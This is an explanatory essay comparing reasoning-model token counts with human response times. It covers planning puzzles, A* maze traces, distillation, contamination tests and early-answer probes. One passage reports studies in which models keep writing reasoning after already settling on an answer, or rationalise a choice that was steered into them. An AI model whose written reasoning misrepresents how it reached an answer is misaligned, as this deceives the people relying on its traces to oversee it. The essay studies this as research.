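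The line is evidence against instance retrieval, though weaker evidence than a similar line would be in arithmetic. The answers to 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 are equally long, but a 500-step plan takes far more writing than a 22-step one. A model that remembered both plans and drafted them in its trace before answering would still use more tokens on the longer one. At Lawsen's rough figure of ten tokens per move, 47 tokens are enough to write a step out four or five times. The better argument against retrieval is that the researchers generated the puzzles at random, with dozens or hundreds of blocks, so the model is very unlikely to have been trained on them.

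The line also rules out an unguided written search. The 22-step puzzle starts with six blocks free to move, and each can go on the table or onto any of the other five towers, which makes about 36 options. The plan moves 11 blocks, so there are around 10¹⁷ sequences of that length. Writing out even a tiny fraction of them would take far more than a thousand tokens.

The two remaining explanations are that the model follows a procedure or that it searches with such good guidance that it rarely leaves the right path. Both predict a straight line, so the slope can't distinguish them. Other features of the study favour the procedure. The formula gives the length of the shortest plan by counting blocks, without comparing alternatives. A procedure can find the plan itself, also without comparing alternatives, by moving whatever covers each target block onto the table and building the tower from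 the bottom. This always gives a shortest plan in these puzzles, so finding one isn't evidence of search.

The puzzles in the last row of the table are a better test, because with two targets in a tower, simple digging can waste steps. Most of the model's valid plans there were about 25–35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that it fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. We would expect this from a system that applies a recipe outside the conditions it suits best. A system that compared whole plans should have avoided some of the extra steps, although a search that stopped at the first workable plan might not have.

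Bohnet and colleagues also emphasise that Gemini solved puzzles on which two classical planning programs ran out of time. The programs had 60 seconds each and were general planners, which use no information about blocks beyond the rules. Their timeouts show that the puzzles are hard for a general search. But specialised methods such as Slaney and Thiébaux's are very fast, so a system that beats a general planner at Blocksworld may be using a good specialised method instead of a better search. They acknowledge in a footnote that they can't rule out that Gemini is repeating a pattern.

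The graph version makes it unlikely that the model depends on words like "stack" and "table", but it doesn't settle this question either. Digging out a target works just as well on a graph, and the solved example in the prompt shows nodes being moved to the root and then back onto a chain.

### Same length, different search

An experiment could separate the effects of plan length and search by keeping plan length fixed and varying the number of nodes expanded. Blocksworld is well suited to this because swapping the start and the goal changes the amount of search while changing little else.

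Take four blocks in a single tower, with the goal of having all four on the table. The shortest plan moves three blocks. There is only one legal first move and there are few options after it, so a program that tries shorter plans before longer ones expands at most 4 states. Now start with the four blocks on the table and ask for the tower. The shortest plan again moves three blocks, but there are 12 possible first moves. With five blocks the difference is much larger:

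| Task | Blocks to move (four blocks) | Most states expanded | Blocks to move (five blocks) | Most states expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower to table | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Table to tower | 3 | 49 | 4 | 381 |

A model that follows a recipe should write about the same number of tokens in both directions, perhaps slightly more for building, which requires the right order. A model that searches without guidance should write many times more for building. A well-guided search would produce token counts similar to the recipe's, so the experiment would also need puzzles in which the obvious next move is often wrong. An experimenter could generate thousands of puzzles with the same number of blocks and the same plan length, then run one fixed search program on all of them. The experimenter could then compare the model's token counts on puzzles where the program expanded few states with its counts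 on puzzles where the program expanded many.

None of the studies above does this. Valmeekam and colleagues used the right measure, but plan length varied with it. In the corridors of Monti and colleagues, a search would expand roughly one more state for every extra square, so the number of states expanded rises with plan length.

In *CubeBench*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set the difficulty of each Rubik's Cube puzzle by the fewest turns needed to solve it. There are always 12 possible quarter turns, so four turns allow 20,736 sequences and eight allow about 430 million. Because solution length and search size grow together, these puzzles can't separate the two measures.

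*CubeBench* also counts turns of the cube instead of tokens. The models could write and run programs. When GPT-5 received the cube as text, it averaged about 86,000 turns on puzzles of one to four moves and 438,000 on puzzles of eight or more. It solved 75% of the shorter puzzles and none of the longer ones. Gao and colleagues found that it had written search programs that try sequences of turns and back up. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 4 and 9 turns on the same two groups. Token counts may miss most of the search when a model has access to tools, because the search takes place in the programs, and a few hundred tokens of code can examine hundreds of thousands of positions.

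*ZebraLogic* (2025), by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, has a better measure of search. Each puzzle gives clues about who lives in which house, and the model has to work out the complete arrangement. The researchers ran a standard logic solver on each puzzle and counted its *conflicts*, the times it reached a contradiction and had to back up. OpenAI's o1 models used more hidden reasoning tokens as the number of conflicts rose, but the token count eventually levelled off.

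This is the best sign so far that token counts can rise with search effort and not just with the length of an answer. But larger grids produce more conflicts and also have more cells to fill in, so the pooled comparison has the same weakness as the others. Comparing puzzles on grids of the same size would largely remove it. Even then, the result would concern deduction from clues, where the solver looks for the one arrangement that fits, and wouldn't show that a model chooses actions based on their consequences.

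## Can a model produce the expected token counts without the matching computation?

If a study kept plan length fixed and found that a model's token counts rose with the amount of search required, the model might still not be searching. Like the people who may have timed an imagined journey across the island, it could have learned how much text a problem of a given difficulty usually gets. It could have learned this in three ways, which lead to different predictions about unfamiliar problems.

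A model can copy the lengths of its training examples. If the worked sums in its training data take 30 tokens for two numbers, 45 for three and 60 for four, it will use roughly as many tokens for new sums of the same sizes. It has no example to copy for a sum of twenty numbers, so the length of its answer should no longer match the number of steps.

A model can also produce the expected token counts by using *surface cues*, which are features of a question that usually correlate with its difficulty. For example, it might write 15 more tokens for every extra plus sign. This rule would still work for sums of twenty numbers, so testing larger problems wouldn't expose it. Problems with a misleading cue would expose it, such as 4,817 + 0 + 0 + 0, which has three plus signs but takes hardly any work.

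Finally, developers can train a model directly to produce a target number of tokens. Its token counts should then follow the target even when the target no longer matches the computation the task requires. Suppose developers train a model to use as many tokens to answer two questions together as it would use in total to answer them separately. If it learns only that, it will write the same total even when the second question repeats the first.

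A model that works through the steps should also write more on unfamiliar problems that need more steps, provided it can solve those problems. It should do worse if someone cuts its trace short.

### Knowing the length in advance

There is some evidence that models set the length of a trace early. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal states, can predict the number of reasoning tokens from the question alone. Changing the strength of one pattern in those states also changes how much the model writes. The experiments mostly used one family of models, Qwen. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) shows that replacing the first token of a trace with one that typically begins longer traces makes the rest significantly longer, even when the other tokens so far are unchanged.

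A model that sets its token count from surface cues needs this kind of early estimate, but an early estimate doesn't show that the later tokens aren't used for computation. A person can look at a long multiplication, judge that it will take two minutes, and then spend two minutes doing it.

Extra information in the prompt also affects response length. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), a model in thinking mode wrote much longer responses when the extra information was misleading than when it was helpful or irrelevant. Some of the added text may reflect real computation, since the model has to resolve a conflict, but the question itself doesn't require that computation.

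### Half a million mazes

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) studied copying in a model whose training examples they controlled completely. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid.

1. They generated 500,000 mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops, so that only one route connects any two open cells.
2. They solved each maze with A\*, a standard search algorithm, and saved a record of its steps.
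3. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters, starting from random values, to write the A\* record as its trace and then the path.
4. They tested it on new mazes of the same kind, on four other kinds of maze, and on 100 grids with no obstacles.
5. They compared the length of each trace with the length of the A\* record for the same problem.

A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and gives each one a score:

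*f* = *g* + *h*

Here *g* is the number of moves from the start, and *h* is the number of moves it would take to reach the goal if there were no walls. A cell four moves from the start and six from the goal scores 4 + 6 = 10. A\* always explores the cell with the lowest score next. The record gains one entry each time A\* adds a cell to the list and another each time it explores one, so its length is proportional to the amount of search.

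The model found a correct path in 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes, and its trace lengths on those mazes tracked A\*'s. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, reports a rank correlation of 0.98, so ranking the mazes by the model's trace length gives almost the same order as ranking them by A\*'s. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, presumably because a few of the model's traces were far too long. On mazes with randomly placed walls, both correlations were 0.02. On the empty grids, the model produced only 5 valid plans in 100, and some of its traces reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without an answer.

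Palod and colleagues conclude that the match on Wilson mazes came from "approximate recall" of the training data. In their view, the length of a trace depends on how far a problem is from the training examples, not on how much work the problem takes.

### Recall, or an algorithm with a piece missing?

The model can't have recalled whole solutions. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ mazes of the kind it trained on, so a new one is almost certainly unlike any it has stored, and each trace has to name cells that are open in the maze at hand. Valmeekam and colleagues checked the traces with a program that simulates each entry. The table gives the results for the model trained on Wilson mazes, with Palod and colleagues' result for empty grids in the last row:

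| Type of problem | Can there be loops? | Correct plans | Correct plans with a fully valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | No | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Kruskal | No | 83.2% | 97.2% |
| Depth-first | No | 54.0% | 92.0% |
| Drunkard's walk | Yes | 0% | – |
| Random walls | Yes | 0% | – |
| No obstacles | Yes | 5% | not given |

Nearly all the correct plans for new Wilson mazes came after a trace with no illegal steps, as we would expect if the model were executing a procedure. If the model recalled anything, it recalled how to carry out steps rather than answers to particular mazes.

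The table also suggests a rival explanation for the failures. The model did well on Kruskal mazes, which come from a different algorithm but also have no loops, and failed almost completely wherever loops were possible. A\* can reach each cell by only one route in a maze without loops, but when there are loops it often reaches a cell a second time and must find the cell's existing entry in its list and keep the shorter route. The training examples never contained this case. So the model could have learned the rest of A\* well and still have failed on an empty grid, which has many alternative routes even though it looks easy to a person.

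Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on random-wall mazes, which can have loops, and its results fit this explanation. It solved 62.1% of the drunkard's-walk mazes, which were new to it, and 40.8% of the Wilson mazes. But across all five kinds of maze, its trace lengths had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with A\*'s.

Another of their experiments fits Palod and colleagues' interpretation better. They trained a model on Wilson mazes whose A\* traces were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those that needed 3,500–4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those that needed 4,000–4,500. If the model had the same small chance of error at every token, and the mazes in each range averaged around its middle, accuracy should have fallen only to about 52% and then 48%. The model therefore seems to have worked reliably only within the lengths it was trained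 on. It most plausibly learned a real but narrow procedure that breaks down both on longer traces and on cases missing from the training examples.

The lack of correlation (0.02) on random-wall mazes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model solved none of them. The result shows that the match disappears when a model can't do the task, but a convincing case of mimicry also needs correct answers.

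It is unclear how far this applies to large reasoning models. The maze model was small and was trained only on mazes and only by imitation, while developers train large models on many kinds of problem and usually with reinforcement learning too. *GIM* (2026), a test whose questions combine several kinds of thinking, reports that token use rises with difficulty in essentially every model, whatever its family or effort setting. But its difficulty scale is a statistical estimate rather than a count of steps.

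### Students that copy a teacher

Developers often build a small reasoning model by *distillation*, which means training it to reproduce a larger model's reasoning traces. If copying examples easily produced a human-like pattern of token counts, distilled models should show one.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested six students of DeepSeek-R1 on the problems from de Varda and colleagues' study, without the visual puzzles. The first phrase in the title comes from a story about someone who copied the way people walk in Handan, failed, and forgot how to walk normally. The researchers correlated the logarithm of each model's token counts with the logarithm of people's response times:

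| Models | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six comparable models without distillation | 0.53 |
| The six students | 0.34 |

The students picked up the form of the teacher's traces. Relative to the teacher's average on each task, their traces had a similar spread of lengths. But across individual problems, their token counts had a correlation of only 0.32 with the teacher's, slightly below the 0.39 for models that had never copied the teacher.

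This limits Vankov and colleagues' explanation that models come to match people by learning from examples in which harder problems have longer solutions. The students learned from a teacher whose traces matched people's times well, but they matched people less well than comparable models without that training. Learning to copy traces evidently doesn't guarantee the same match with people.

It doesn't rule out copying in general, because the six tasks may have been unlike most of the students' training examples. If the students were copying, the match should be poor on unfamiliar problems but could be good on familiar ones, as it was for the maze model. To find out whether they were copying, researchers would have to test them on new problems drawn from the same source as their training data.

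Hu and colleagues also report that students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the comparison models, and they see this fixed multiplier as the mechanism behind the loss. It can't be the whole mechanism, because multiplying every token count by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm and leaves the correlation unchanged. The students must also have shifted tokens from some problems to others, or their response lengths must have become more random. Each model answered each problem once, so the study can't distinguish these possibilities.

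Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers counted the tokens in the trace for the students but in the whole response for the comparison models. Hu and colleagues attribute the human-like pattern to reinforcement learning, but the models without R1's reasoning training already reached 0.53 and 0.56, so most of the match comes from something else. The students were also more accurate than the comparison models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%, so a model can get better at these problems while its token counts match human effort less closely.

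### The price of two problems together

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, start from what an ideal cost profile would look like. Let κ(*x*) be the smallest number of basic steps that solves question *x*, and *C*(*x*) the average number of reasoning tokens a model spends on it. They propose that in an efficient model the two are roughly proportional:

*C*(*x*) ≈ α κ(*x*)

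Nobody can calculate κ for most questions, so Zhang and colleagues test two consequences. A question that needs more steps should take at least as many tokens, and two unrelated questions asked together should take about as many as the two asked separately:

*C*(*x*₁ and *x*₂) ≈ *C*(*x*₁) + *C*(*x*₂)

The test of steps used 40 questions in 30 versions each, where version 1 applies an operation once and version 30 applies it 30 times. Across ten models, the rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the token count ranged from 0.875 to 0.995. But these questions typically state the number of repetitions, so a model could write more just because the prompt contains a larger number.

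The test of addition is harder to pass with such a cue. Zhang and colleagues made 250 pairs of maths problems from different subjects and calculated

deviation = Σ |*C*(both) − (*C*(first) + *C*(second))| / Σ (*C*(first) + *C*(second))

A score of zero means that a model uses exactly as many tokens on two questions together as on the two separately. The ten models scored between 0.32 and 0.53, with the highest score going to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One pair combined a question about how many assortments of six cookies can be chosen from three kinds with a question about the remainder of a long polynomial. When the questions were asked separately, the model averaged 2,177 tokens on the first and 3,547 on the second, and always got both right. When they were asked together, it averaged 732 tokens instead of the sum, 5,724, and was right only 25% of the time.

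Later work supports this. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) finds that models use fewer thinking tokens per task when a prompt contains more tasks, and that accuracy falls most on tasks that normally need long reasoning. Because adding a task changes how many tokens these models use on the others, subtraction like Donders's is a poor way to estimate how many tokens a step takes.

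Zhang and colleagues then trained four models to follow the additive pattern. For each pair of questions, they collected eight traces from a larger model answering the first question, eight answering the second and eight answering both together. They then picked one trace of each kind, all with correct answers, so that the length of the trace for both questions was as close as possible to the sum of the other two. These three traces became training examples. Training on about 3,900 examples cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's deviation by 40.5%, from 0.528 to 0.314. An eight-billion-parameter model's deviation fell from 0.423 to 0.328.

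Training can therefore produce this profile of token counts. The selection depended only on whether the answers were right and how long the traces were, not on whether the combined trace contained the same steps as the separate ones. A researcher who didn't know how the model was trained might conclude from its additive token counts that it was solving two problems in turn.

But the models also became more accurate, which mere padding wouldn't explain. Zhang and colleagues compared them with a control group that learned from randomly chosen correct traces by the same larger model:

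| Model | Average accuracy before | After ordinary training | After additive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 1.5 billion parameters | 47.6% | 49.3% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 7 billion | 61.5% | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 8 billion | 54.5% | 57.5% | 59.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 59.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% |

In the cookie example, the small model averaged 4,300 tokens on the two problems together after the training and was right 87.5% of the time, so it had probably been skipping work it needed to do. Accuracy may instead have improved because selecting for additive lengths filtered out unusually long or short traces, leaving cleaner examples that helped whether or not their lengths added up. Choosing traces of typical length for each question, without regard to the pairs, would test this.

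The two readings are compatible, because training a model towards a length can change how much it computes as well as how much it writes. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce an additive profile, but it isn't a clear example of a model producing that profile without the matching computation. The 40.5% drop is also measured against the original model, not the control group, so some of it may come from learning from a better model.

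### The right path from the wrong maze

A trace can help even when its content has nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues kept the 500,000 Wilson mazes and their correct paths, but paired each maze with the A\* trace from a different one. A model trained on these swapped traces solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on the right traces and 10.0% for one trained on paths alone. None of the traces it generated was valid for the maze it was solving. Reinforcement learning later raised its accuracy to 99.5%, but it still generated no valid traces.

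The swapped traces sometimes helped more on unfamiliar mazes too. A model trained on random-wall mazes with swapped traces solved 95.4% of drunkard's-walk mazes, compared with 62.1% for one trained with correct traces. Mixing correct and swapped traces worked less well. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when a small share of the traces were swapped and recovered as the share grew. This suggests that the models benefited more from consistent traces than from meaningful ones.

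Here the model must find the correct path somewhere other than in its written steps, perhaps in its internal states while it writes, as some models do with filler tokens. The length of its trace can't measure that work either, because trace length was unrelated to maze difficulty in its training examples.

Models trained on ordinary traces do depend on what the text contains. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B partway through a trace and made them answer. Accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points in both models when the researchers replaced the partial trace with one of the same length from another question. Shuffled or random tokens reduced accuracy less than a coherent trace about the wrong question did. So the maze result shows that a model can learn to use tokens without using their meaning, but it doesn't show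 that every reasoning model does so.

### Answers that arrive before the trace ends

Even a meaningful trace may continue after the model has reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with three methods, each applied at many points in a trace. A probe predicted the final answer from the model's internal states. *Forced answering* cut the trace off and made the model choose an answer. Another language model checked whether the text so far had reached an answer.

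On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering often gave the correct answer from the beginning, long before the text indicated one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Stopping the models once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

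One question was about what people meant by "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's eventual answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. A researcher who counted those tokens would infer effort, though the model had most likely retrieved a stored fact.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a probe may pick up the word a model is about to write instead of the answer it has settled on. They tested this on reasoning problems with several candidate answers, just before the trace first mentioned a wrong one. In Qwen3.5-4B, their probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, which is close to chance. With a different model and probe on MMLU questions, the final answer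 was easier to decode than the upcoming candidate. Boppana and colleagues are partly protected from this objection because they used forced answering, which tests what the model can answer. Even so, a model that gives the right answer when forced may still be considering others.

A model's choice of action can also form early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine. In some cases the probe predicted the choice correctly before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the model's internal states towards the opposite choice changed its behaviour in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often contained a rationalisation of the new choice. The same push made the models' reasoning longer, although the tasks were no harder.

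*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) proposes a measure that leaves out the redundant part of a trace. It defines a problem's difficulty for a model as the length of the shortest opening section of a trace from which the model can give the correct answer. This should reflect how much computation the problem takes better than the full length does, though a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question would make it too small.

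### Stopping sooner or working faster

If much of a trace is redundant, a model might lose nothing by writing less. Carlon and colleagues tested whether shorter traces are more efficient or merely end earlier. They stopped Qwen3-14B at fixed points on a set of general questions and found that the reasoning tokens were useful on average, with accuracy rising from 50.4% with no reasoning to 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192.

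For each question, they then compared a completed trace that GPT-OSS had written at low or medium effort with a high-effort trace cut to the same length. The completed traces led to the correct answer 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more often.

The lower-effort model had stopped on its own, so its answer was ready while the high-effort model was still generating. To separate this effect from more efficient reasoning, Carlon and colleagues cut off every trace at 512 tokens. Most of the lower-effort model's advantage came from questions it had already finished. On questions where both were still generating, the differences in accuracy were small and went in both directions. High effort could also be more accurate once the model was allowed to finish. A short trace at low effort is therefore poor evidence that a problem needed few steps, or that the model had the answer stored, because the model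 may just have stopped earlier.

By contrast, Carlon and colleagues prompted Qwen3-14B to be concise and told it a token limit, which shortened its traces by 12–17% but didn't consistently improve accuracy at the same length. Raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median trace on GPQA-Diamond only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

Asking the model to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer worked better. At 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%, and the gain was still 2.7 points among questions where neither trace had ended. An instruction can change how much a model gets done in a given number of tokens, so two experimenters could measure different token counts for the same problems because they worded their prompts differently.

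## Which added tests separate stored answers from computed ones?

Recording only time or tokens shows what accompanies an answer, but not what the answer depends on. A model may, for example, write a long trace that it doesn't need. Experimenters can test for dependence by taking resources away, such as by cutting the trace short. If a system computes an answer, removing something the computation needs should make the answer slower or worse. The effect should be much smaller if the answer is stored.

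### Keeping people's memory busy

A second task that occupies working memory should slow people less when they remember an answer than when they compute it. Someone who solves 7 + 5 by counting up from 7 has to keep track of the total and of how many counts they have made, while someone who remembers 12 has less to keep track of.

Cragg, Richardson and colleagues (2017), in *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, tested this on 39 adults and 83 children aged 9 to 14. They told people which method to use: counting, retrieving the answer, or decomposition, which means breaking the sum into easier parts. In one version, people heard a series of animal names as they worked. In the easy condition they clicked when they heard "dog". In the memory condition they clicked when a name was the same as the one before, so they always had to keep the last name in mind. The easy condition is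 a control, because doing any two things at once slows people down. The adults' average times were:

| Method | No second task | Easy task | Memory task | Rise from easy to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2,377 ms | 2,612 ms | 2,812 ms | 200 ms (8%) |
| Decomposition | 1,483 ms | 1,675 ms | 1,858 ms | 183 ms (11%) |
| Retrieval | 830 ms | 1,021 ms | 1,107 ms | 86 ms (8%) |

Cragg and colleagues concluded that the memory task interfered to a similar extent with all three methods: counting, decomposition and retrieval. Earlier studies had found more interference with counting. In *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* (Hubber, Gilmore and Cragg, 2014), for example, students said random letters aloud once a second while they added. This slowed counting the most, decomposition less and retrieval the least.

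Cragg and colleagues see no clear explanation for the disagreement, but some of it may come from scale. They analysed the logarithms of the times, which compares percentage changes, while Hubber and colleagues compared milliseconds. In milliseconds, the adults in the table also slowed down more than twice as much when counting as when retrieving. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because in another of Hubber and colleagues' experiments, counting and decomposition were about equally fast under an easy task, but a memory task slowed counting more than decomposition.

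Retrieval slowed in all of these experiments, so slowing under a memory load doesn't by itself show that someone is computing. Half of the sums included a number from 13 to 29, and few people can have memorised sums like 27 + 8, so some "retrieval" was probably quick calculation. A more informative test would be whether the load steepens the slope, meaning that it impairs performance more on harder problems. If every step of a computation needs working memory, a load should impair performance more on problems with more steps. Cragg and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Hecht in which a memory load made people worse overall when they retrieved answers, but the effect was no larger on hard problems than on easy ones.

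### Taking the trace away

An experimenter can completely remove a model's trace, but not a person's working memory. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the trace to detect *contamination*, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. Like Greenblatt, they made each model answer immediately, either by starting its reply for it or by asking for only the answer.

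They tested two small models built for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math, on problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The developers' own reports confirm that both models trained on these problems. For comparison, Lan and colleagues used GSM1K, a set published after the models' training data ended. They also made two kinds of altered problem. In the original of one, a stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the question is how many pages each book has on average (160). One alteration changed the wording and kept the numbers. The other also changed the numbers, to 5 notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages, which makes the answer 270. The table shows how often the models were right without a trace:

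| Model and problems | Original | New wording | New wording and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K (in training) | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH (in training) | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH (in training) | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (not in training) | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (not in training) | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |

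When the models couldn't write a trace, changing the numbers lowered accuracy only on problems from the training data. When they could, they did about equally well on the original and changed problems.

Lan and colleagues turn each comparison into a score. If *p* is the probability of a gap at least this large in a model that hasn't seen the problems, then for *p* below about 0.37

*B* = 1 / (−*e* × *p* × ln *p*) and confidence = *B* / (*B* + 1)

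The score is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming even odds beforehand, so a score of 0.5 means no evidence of contamination. A *p* of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, gives a *B* of 2.5 and a score of only 0.71. Nearly all the scores for GSM8K and MATH were above 0.9, while those for GSM1K were between 0.50 and 0.56.

The researchers then deliberately contaminated two models by training each on reworded versions of half the problems in a set. They tested each model on the original wording of both halves. The scores were close to 1 for the half the model had trained on and between 0.50 and 0.64 for the other half. This is the most convincing part of the study because the researchers knew which problems the models had seen.

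### Computing without writing

A correct answer without a written reasoning trace is poor evidence that a model had stored the answer, because a capable model may work it out without writing out any steps, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with random arithmetic. Qwen2.5-Math, a much weaker model, got 31.3% of the MATH problems right after their numbers had been changed, and it can't have stored those answers.

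Changing the numbers addresses this objection for a set of problems as a whole. The score on the changed problems estimates how much the model can do without writing, so only the remaining 18 points of the original score count as evidence of storage. This assumes that the changed problems are as hard as the originals. Human raters judged 187 of 200 pairs equally hard, and the GSM1K results also suggest that the changes added little difficulty. A proof that a problem requires a minimum number of tokens would rule out silent computation more directly, but few such proofs apply to real problems.

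The comparison doesn't show which individual answers a model had stored. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, where they tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on school maths problems in 11 languages. For each model and language, they kept only the problems that the model had solved without a reasoning trace at least once in ten attempts. They then made two versions of each problem, one with a single number changed so that the answer should change, and one reworded to keep the same answer.

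A model that retrieves a stored answer should keep giving it after a number in the problem is changed, even though it is now wrong. When the largest model was tested in English without a trace, at least one of its ten attempts gave the old answer on 32% of the problems. This fell to 20% when the model could write a trace. Both figures are somewhat too high, because about 10% of the edits mistakenly left the answer the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recompute. The low rate of old answers only partly supports this, since a model that doesn't repeat the old answer may have guessed wrong instead of computing the new one.

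On the reworded problems, the same model scored 81% without a trace and 99% with one. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of real reasoning. It is evidence against a memory tied to the exact words, but a model can also link a stored answer to a question's meaning. Lan and colleagues found that the models kept 57–70% of their advantage on familiar problems after rewording. So rewording mainly tests how a model stored an answer, and changing the numbers is the better test of whether it computed one.

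Models are less able to solve hard problems by silent computation. Liu and colleagues cut traces at many points and scored how often a model could give the right answer before it appeared in the text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest model scored 0.53 in English on the school problems and 0.06 on problems from AIME, an American competition. If such a model answered many AIME problems with no trace, it would be more likely to have stored the answers than computed them. The same result would be weaker evidence of storage in a stronger model, so experimenters need to measure silent computation in each model they test.

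### Answers that settle in early layers

If a model has stored an answer, it might also appear sooner within a single forward pass. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for this at the point where a model begins its answer. The researchers applied the model's final calculation to each layer, as Chen and colleagues did to find deep-thinking tokens, and recorded the probability of each digit from 0 to 9. One digit tended to dominate in earlier layers on problems that the models could complete word for word from a fragment, while the preference built up more gradually on problems the researchers treated as new.

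A small classifier trained to tell contaminated problems from clean ones flagged 95.6% of the contaminated problems and 5.6% of the clean ones for Qwen-2.5-7B. After the problems were reworded, it still flagged 63.1% of the contaminated ones, while a test based on completing the text caught only 16.7%. Translating the problems into French reduced the classifier's detection rate to 20.0%.

This evidence has a weakness that trace removal with changed numbers doesn't have. The contaminated and clean problems came from different competitions and test sets, so the classifier may have learned to tell the sets apart. A model may also settle early on the answer to an easy question, even if it computes that answer. When He and colleagues applied the classifier to maths questions from MMLU, a well-known test, a model's accuracy was 33 points higher on the questions the classifier flagged as contaminated.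 The model could have done better on those questions because it had memorised them or because they were easier.

Their experiment with deliberate exposure avoids this difficulty by keeping the problems the same. Before extra training, the classifier flagged 2.2% of them. After the heaviest training on them, it flagged 45.1%, and the model could complete 78.5% of them exactly. Exposure therefore does produce the early pattern, but the classifier missed more than half of the problems the model had trained on, so a problem it doesn't flag may still have a stored answer.

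### Solving the problem that isn't there

A model can also store a familiar solution method and apply it where it doesn't belong. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 84 maths problems and 80 puzzles, altered so that the usual solution no longer worked. In Fibonacci's classic puzzle, the task is to count pairs of rabbits that breed every month. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the number never changes. One reasoning model treated them as temporarily infertile and worked through the usual sequence. Qwen3-32B solved 68% of the altered puzzles with reasoning off but only 37% with it on, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well both ways.

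Jang and colleagues also cut Qwen3-32B's traces at different lengths, on AIME problems and on altered versions of them:

| Limit on the trace | Altered problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No added limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

The model evidently hadn't stored the answers to most of the original problems, because it needed thousands of tokens to solve them. On the altered problems, it returned to the familiar solution more often when its traces were longer. There were only 34 altered problems, and the changes may have shortened some of the solutions, but the two columns move in opposite directions at every step.

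In this case, the model executes a procedure that doesn't fit the question. It carries out many steps, and its token count may well rise with difficulty, but the steps don't follow from the conditions in the question. A test that only checks whether a model needs its trace would correctly classify this as computation, but it wouldn't detect that the model had computed the answer to a different question.

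### Blocksworld in disguise

The model o1-preview took longer on Blocksworld puzzles disguised with new names and solved fewer of them. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 97.8% with the standard names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings of letters. Llama 3.1 405B, which had no training in long reasoning, fell from 62.6% with the standard names to 0.8% with misleading ones.

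o1-preview can't have stored plans written in random strings that the researchers had only just generated, so it must have computed something. What the drop means is less clear. The puzzles came from PlanBench, a public test, so some ordinary answers may have come from memory. But a disguised puzzle is also harder to read. The word "stack" tells a model roughly what the action does, while a random string tells it nothing, so the model has to keep going back to the definition. The random version also used a different prompt format, so the names may not explain all of the difference between 52.8% and 37.3%.

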